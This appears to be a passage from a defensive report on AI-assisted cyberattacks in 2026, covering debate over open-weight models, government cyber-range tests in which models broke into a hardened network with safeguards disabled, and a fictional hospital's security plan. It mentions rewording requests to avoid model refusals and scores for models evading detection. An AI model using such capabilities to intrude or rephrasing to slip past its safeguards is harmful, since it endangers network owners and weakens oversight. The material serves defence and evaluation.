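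However, the CISA figures for 2026 include only flaws published by mid-July, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and before the rise the British agency saw. They are good evidence that the spring and early summer were calm, but they don't cover the autumn. Lbath and colleagues also found that no source yet attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI. They think defenders may have coped with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet use AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues record.

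### Nathan Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, a prominent defender of open models who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the delay of six to 18 months before open models match closed ones was "a total blessing". He reasoned that it left time to watch new capabilities while still allowing useful open models.

In early autumn he went further, concluding that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He thought a leak would have increased hacking by speeding up existing trends, without a sudden jump. He wrote that people who warned of disaster had made a testable prediction, and that the evidence so far was against it.

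A run of critical flaws, including those in PHP, followed in what some called Black October. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He stressed that he is not a security expert, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software. He gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He also noted that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. For instance, the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 works only if the victim visits the attacker's website.

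Black October is weaker evidence against Lambert than it first appears, because it was defenders with a closed model who showed how dangerous the PHP flaws were, and no mass exploitation followed that month. The British agency's report, published almost four weeks after his essay, is stronger evidence against him because it describes attackers using open models. But it describes them using old methods faster and at lower cost, which is close to the acceleration he predicted.

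GLM-5.3 is a reasonable stand-in for Mythos Preview in its ability to build exploits. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 built complete browser-engine exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. But GLM-5.3 was released in late August, after Glasswing's partners had spent more than four months finding and fixing flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same skill before most of that work was done. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release therefore fit Lambert's view that the delay was hardly needed and the view that it worked equally well.

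Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, makes a stronger claim for open models. In The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong*, he argues that they increase safety by making defence easier, and gives Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 as a clear example. The example does show that one capable security team benefited. The British agency's attackers also benefited from open models, and nobody has yet measured either benefit well enough to say which is larger.

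## What defenders can prepare

The AI-assisted attackers that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tracked in autumn 2026 exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used AI agents to run software that security testers had built for practice attacks. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

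How a defender can respond depends on what it controls. Larkspur's volunteers can change their own code, but not the software inside a fifteen-year-old scanner. A hospital can't change either one, but it can decide which machines run Larkspur's code and who can reach those machines.

### Software makers and maintainers

A software maker that searches its own code can fix flaws before anyone exploits them, including flaws that are still unknown. In April, Anthropic's security team advised organisations to start with the models already publicly available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. Those models could already find serious flaws in web applications, encryption libraries and the Linux kernel, and December's public models are considerably better.

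The greater demand is usually on people's time. When AISI ran several models against its own live systems, they found and exploited critical flaws that its staff had missed, such as misconfigured access controls. The best models combined several flaws to reach restricted data. Having models read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise. An engineer who knew the code found that many of the problems were less serious than reported, and that some were deliberate compromises. A maker without such an engineer would struggle to tell which reports to ignore.

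The volunteers are therefore best placed to search Larkspur for flaws, and the records company to search its own product. If the company finds a flaw in Larkspur, it should reproduce the problem before reporting it to the volunteers, ideally with a patch. The models' safeguards will block some makers' requests. Axios reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates. Makers should be able to avoid some of these refusals by asking a model to find and fix a flaw without asking for an exploit.

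Makers can also have a model check each change before release. This takes less work than searching a whole program, because the model reads only a few hundred new lines and the code around them, and the developer who wrote the lines still remembers what they are for. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone expect such checks to favour defenders in the long run. They also point out that most of the code in use was written without such checks, and that a tool that reads only the changed files will miss a flaw that depends on the rest of the program.

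Memory-safe languages prevent attackers from using a whole class of flaws to take over a program. Suppose Larkspur is written in C, which leaves the programmer to keep track of memory. If a file contains a false number that the code doesn't check, Larkspur can write past the space it set aside, and an attacker may be able to use that to take control. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the program would normally check the limit automatically and stop. The attacker could still crash the program but could not take it over this way, even if nobody ever discovered the mistake.

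This protection doesn't cover other mistakes, such as forgetting to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. Rewriting existing code is also slow and can introduce new errors. A sensible order is to write new code in the safer language first, then replace the parts that read files or messages from strangers, such as the code that opens documents in Larkspur.

The last job is to get fixes to users faster. Anthropic's team advised makers to turn on automatic updates where they can, and to treat any update that fixes a catalogued flaw in a component as urgent. Fixes arrive late when they must pass through several makers, as happened with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The fix was simple, and people who ran their own web servers installed it quickly. But people who used industrial controllers or network equipment containing OpenSSL had to wait weeks for the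 manufacturer to rebuild and test its product, Murphy and Stone write. They never got a fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

The records company can avoid most of this delay by keeping a list of every component it uses and being ready to ship a small security fix separately from its next big release. Doing this means paying for testing at short notice and occasionally shipping a faulty update. Faster patching also doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has found.

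### Operators of networks

An intruder has to reach one of the hospital's machines, get into it, gain wider access and find the patient records before stealing or locking them. The hospital can interfere with each step without knowing which flaw the intruder will use.

First, an organization needs to know what machines and software it has. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a component of its websites, and patched its systems within days, but it missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and copied records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice them. The company had relied on employees to know what software ran where, although auditors had already told it to build an accurate inventory. Software that continually lists every machine and program would probably have found the forgotten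 application.

An inventory also shows what the hospital can switch off. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's NCSC advised organisations on 1 December to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. If the hospital closes an old login page for suppliers, outsiders can't exploit flaws in it, known or unknown.

Patching within hours is realistic for the few systems that can be reached from the internet. It is less realistic for thousands of desktop computers, where installing urgent patches within days would be much better than usual. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. US agencies had asked for similar speed during October's PHP emergency.

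Passwords need a second check, such as a hardware key that the user plugs in. Only 40% of the businesses in the survey had introduced two-factor logins. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. A second check would have stopped some of these intrusions, but it doesn't help when an intruder exploits a flaw that bypasses the login.

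Other measures limit what an intruder can do once inside. A receptionist's computer needs access to the records program, but not to the database behind it or to the backup server. The hospital can block those connections by dividing its network, and can remove permissions that people and programs do not use. The intruder then has to find a way through each boundary, and each attempt is a chance for someone to notice.

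To catch a break-in, defenders need a record of connections and logins, software that picks out unusual ones, and a person or program to respond. Anthropic's team recommended automating the response, because more published flaws will lead to more attempted break-ins. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is that an attacker whose agent crashes a server loses only one target, while a hospital whose agent disconnects the wrong machine may interrupt surgery. The hospital could let software isolate an office laptop automatically but require a person's approval before it disconnects anything on a ward.

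Finally, the hospital has to be able to recover. It needs a copy of its data that an intruder with an administrator's password cannot delete, and staff who have practised restoring it.

| Measure | Stage of attack it interrupts | Does it help against an unknown flaw? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | None directly, but other measures depend on it | Only once someone identifies the flaw | Scanning software and regular corrections |
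| Closing unneeded internet services | First contact | Yes, if the flaw is in a closed service | Finding out who still uses each service |
| Urgent patching | Entry or spread through a known flaw | No | Testing and downtime |
| Second login check | Entry with a stolen password | Only if the attacker still has to log in | Keys and help-desk time |
| Divided network and fewer permissions | Movement towards valuable systems | Yes | Engineering time and some blocked work |
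| Monitoring | Any stage that leaves unusual traces | Yes, if someone responds in time | Staff at all hours |
| Protected backups and rehearsals | Recovery after damage | Yes for locked data, no for stolen data | Storage and staff days |

### Equipment that nobody can patch

Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned in November that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

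Some old technology is hard to fix, even when its owner is willing to pay for updates. A hospital scanner may still take excellent pictures but run an operating system that nobody supports any more. The hospital can put the scanner on its own small network, behind a firewall that only lets it send images to the archive. An intruder on an office computer then can't reach the scanner directly, whatever flaws it has. If the manufacturer's technicians need remote access, the hospital can turn it on only for scheduled sessions.

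Isolation moves the risk to the firewall and the archive, so the hospital has to patch those first and watch them closely. A protective device can be the weak point, as it was in October, when intruders broke into firewalls that contained an old copy of PHP. Monitoring is easier here than elsewhere, because something is plainly wrong when a scanner that normally contacts one server suddenly tries fifty. Isolation takes engineering work and causes some inconvenience for the staff who use the machine.

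Replacement is the only permanent remedy, but it is often very expensive. Buyers can at least avoid adding to the problem. Murphy and Stone suggest checking a supplier's record of breaches and patches before signing a contract, since the buyer has much less influence afterwards. A hospital should also ask how many years of security updates the price includes.

### How well ordinary defences hold up

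In August, *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) said that AI helped attackers exploit existing gaps but did not yet get them into systems with sound basic security. On 1 December, results from AISI's hardest cyber range cast doubt on whether that was still true.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a cyber range built as an enterprise network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The designers considered how attackers might approach the network and, unlike in AISI's first ranges, planted no route into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

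Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed theories about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

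The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers could not repeat it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The mistake made the test somewhat easier than AISI intended, but real networks contain mistakes too. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be worrying for a hospital.

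Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more reassuring result. The model scored 100% on the company's tests of attacking networks and of finding and exploiting flaws, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, because a large network offers more possible ways in than a single hardened target, and Zero Energy had that mistake in its set-up. Either way, good defences still matter, but they need to be closer to those of Irregular's targets than to the average company's.

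Some evidence also suggests that ordinary defences slow the models attackers can download. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded less often on the patched, more restricted version of AISI's small company network than on the original, and it never completed Zero Energy. There were few attempts and the networks differed in several ways, but the results are all consistent with this effect.

No single control is enough against an attacker who can afford to keep trying. Suppose a network has four controls, each of which independently stops 80% of attempts. One attempt in 625 would get past all four. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 attempts would cost $16,800 and have about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose the same administrator's password opens two of the four controls, so that those two always fail together. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises to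 about 55%. Adding a fifth control may therefore help less than ensuring that one mistake cannot defeat two of the existing ones.

The models' running times suggest that defenders should also prioritize responding to alerts quickly, including on weekends. If an attack starts at six on Friday evening and nobody reads the alerts until nine on Monday morning, the attacker has 63 hours, which is longer than the median run of either Astra model. A team that responded within four hours could have interrupted even the fastest run, provided that the early steps set off an alarm.

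Defenders might often detect attacks by AI models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC found in March that such attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Those were older models, but Irregular scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 51% for evasion and GPT-6 Astra at 52%, so evasion had barely improved while other skills had. Nobody has shown what would happen on Zero Energy with a security team at work. Until someone does, preventive controls are best seen as a way to slow attackers down long enough for people to respond.

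### Small organisations

Most small organisations have no such people. These organisations make up much of critical infrastructure, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes, and can give attackers a way into the larger companies they supply. About 200 organisations got early access to Mythos Preview, but few of them were small.

Some of what these organisations need is cheap. Murphy and Stone would start by giving one senior person the authority to approve security changes, and by measuring how long patches take to reach every machine. Cloud software also helps, because the supplier installs the patches. But advice alone won't change much where nobody has time to follow it, and only 19% of the businesses in the UK survey had given staff any security training in the past year.

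Open-weight models are free to download, but running them costs money. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A small hospital could rent that hardware or choose a weaker model, but it would still need someone who could judge the results. Small organisations will therefore benefit from open weights mostly through the companies and public bodies that serve them.

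Sharing security monitoring among hospitals looks more promising. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch all the time takes about five full-time staff once holidays and illness are included. One hospital can rarely afford that. If ten hospitals share a monitoring team, each pays half of one full-time salary for each person on watch, and the team can use a capable model that none of the hospitals could run alone. But the team needs privileged access to all ten networks, so an intruder who got into its systems might reach every one of them. The hospitals should give the team only the permissions it needs and keep their backups out of its reach.

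Murphy and Stone suggest that governments provide or subsidise security audits for smaller organisations. But Equifax's own auditors had listed eight deficiencies in its patching before the attack, which suggests that an audit is not much use without the money and authority to act on it. A grant that pays for an audit and the three most urgent repairs would probably do more good than one that pays for three audits.

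Murphy and Stone also want people to be able to sue a company that loses their data after failing to take reasonable precautions. This would give large companies a reason to invest in security, because much of the harm from a breach currently falls on their customers. It would do less for small organisations, which may not know the rule exists. Security specialists are already scarce, so organisations that wait for a wave of attacks before adopting any of these remedies will have to compete for them.

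### Countries that depend on another state's permission

A well-funded defender can also lose access because of the country it is in. The June export order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models everywhere, including for users in allied countries. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski count every country except the United States and China as dependent, because those two control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading models.

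Woodward and Rogoyski do not think most of these countries can solve the problem by training their own models. A single training run for a leading model may cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and the price keeps rising. Running somebody else's model costs much less. They estimate tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for domestic computers that could serve a government and its critical infrastructure. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost a few million, and a team able to test and operate models would cost tens of millions a year.

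The main practical advice is to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The government should store the weights itself and regularly practise switching over, because a download site can close as suddenly as a paid service. This concern is realistic, since the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July, and China could restrict its own developers too. Similarly, a June memorandum directs US national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of how those models operate.

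Dependent countries can also negotiate for published criteria, advance warning, and exemptions for cyber agencies and incident responders. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence with reliance on satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Promises of access are useful, but a country cannot enforce them in an emergency.

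A stored open-weight model would be weaker than the best closed one but good enough for sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. It is most useful during an investigation, as Hugging Face found in July when leading closed models blocked its requests. The case for anything more ambitious, such as training a model, is weaker. People everywhere still receive the patches that American companies write with restricted models, and Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think that a pound spent on basic security almost certainly protects more today than a pound spent on training a model.

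### A six-month plan for one hospital

Aldermere General is a fictional regional hospital with 2,000 computers, nine systems reachable from the internet, and 70 devices that nobody can patch. It uses the records software that contains Larkspur. Two of its nine IT staff handle security alongside other work, and nobody is on duty at night.

The hospital assumes that open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-May 2027, six months after its release in mid-November 2026. In July, AISI described such a lag as time for defenders to prepare and measured it at four to seven months. One of the six months will have passed by the time Aldermere's board approves a plan in mid-December. Attackers can already download a model that sometimes breaks into weakly defended networks, so the hospital starts with the weaknesses that such a model could exploit now.

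If each of the two security staff spends half their time on the plan, they have about 105 working days between them. The plan uses 90 and leaves about 15 for unexpected work. These figures are illustrative.

| Finish by | Work | Staff days | How the hospital checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Close unused internet services; require hardware keys for administrators and remote logins | 15 | An outside scan finds only approved services, and a password alone no longer works |
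| Mid-February | Build an automatic inventory; keep one backup that no network account can delete | 20 | Staff restore the records database onto a spare server |
| Mid-March | Join a monitoring service shared with nine other hospitals; speed up patching | 20 | A test patch reaches the nine exposed systems in a day and 95% of other supported computers in a week |
| Mid-April | Move the 70 unpatchable devices onto separate networks | 20 | An office computer cannot connect to any of them |
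| Mid-May | Rehearse a night-time intrusion and a day without the records system | 15 | The monitoring team isolates a test machine within two hours, and wards can work on paper |

The order matters because the lag might be shorter than expected. If open-weight models caught up after four months, in mid-March, Aldermere would have stronger logins, a safe backup and someone watching at night. Its scanners would still be on the main network, a serious gap but less serious than having no usable backup.

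One person also needs the authority to take a system offline. Aldermere gives it to the deputy medical director, who can weigh the risk to patients from an attack against the risk from a shutdown. A named substitute covers nights. The purchasing department asks the records company for a list of its software components, a promise to ship urgent fixes within three days, and a date for moving to newer cryptography. The monitoring service runs an AI model for all ten members, so the hospital does not buy its own.

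In the May rehearsal, an attacker has used a flaw with no patch to take over the website where patients read their records. The hospital can't close the website for good, but the website's server can retrieve only 300 patients' records an hour from the records program, and it can't reach the backups or the scanners. When the server tries to contact other machines, the monitoring team disconnects it. If the team does this within two hours of the takeover, the attacker gets at most 600 of the hospital's 400,000 records. If nobody notices until Monday, 63 hours after the takeover, the attacker gets up to 18,900.

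After mid-May, the hospital should expect attackers to have a model that can break into a well-designed network, so it has to keep its defences up to date. Each week, staff compare a new outside scan with the approved list and investigate every patch that missed its deadline. Every three months, they restore a different system from backup. Twice a year, the monitoring service attacks a copy of the hospital's network with the best open-weight model available, and the hospital fixes any weaknesses the attack exploited.

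Aldermere also replaces ten of the unpatchable devices a year, beginning with those that would harm patients most if they failed. Replacing them all at that rate will take seven years, and by then the makers of some newer equipment will have stopped supporting it. The two security staff therefore can't return to their old duties when the plan ends. The hospital needs to make their half-time security work permanent and hire someone to take over those duties.
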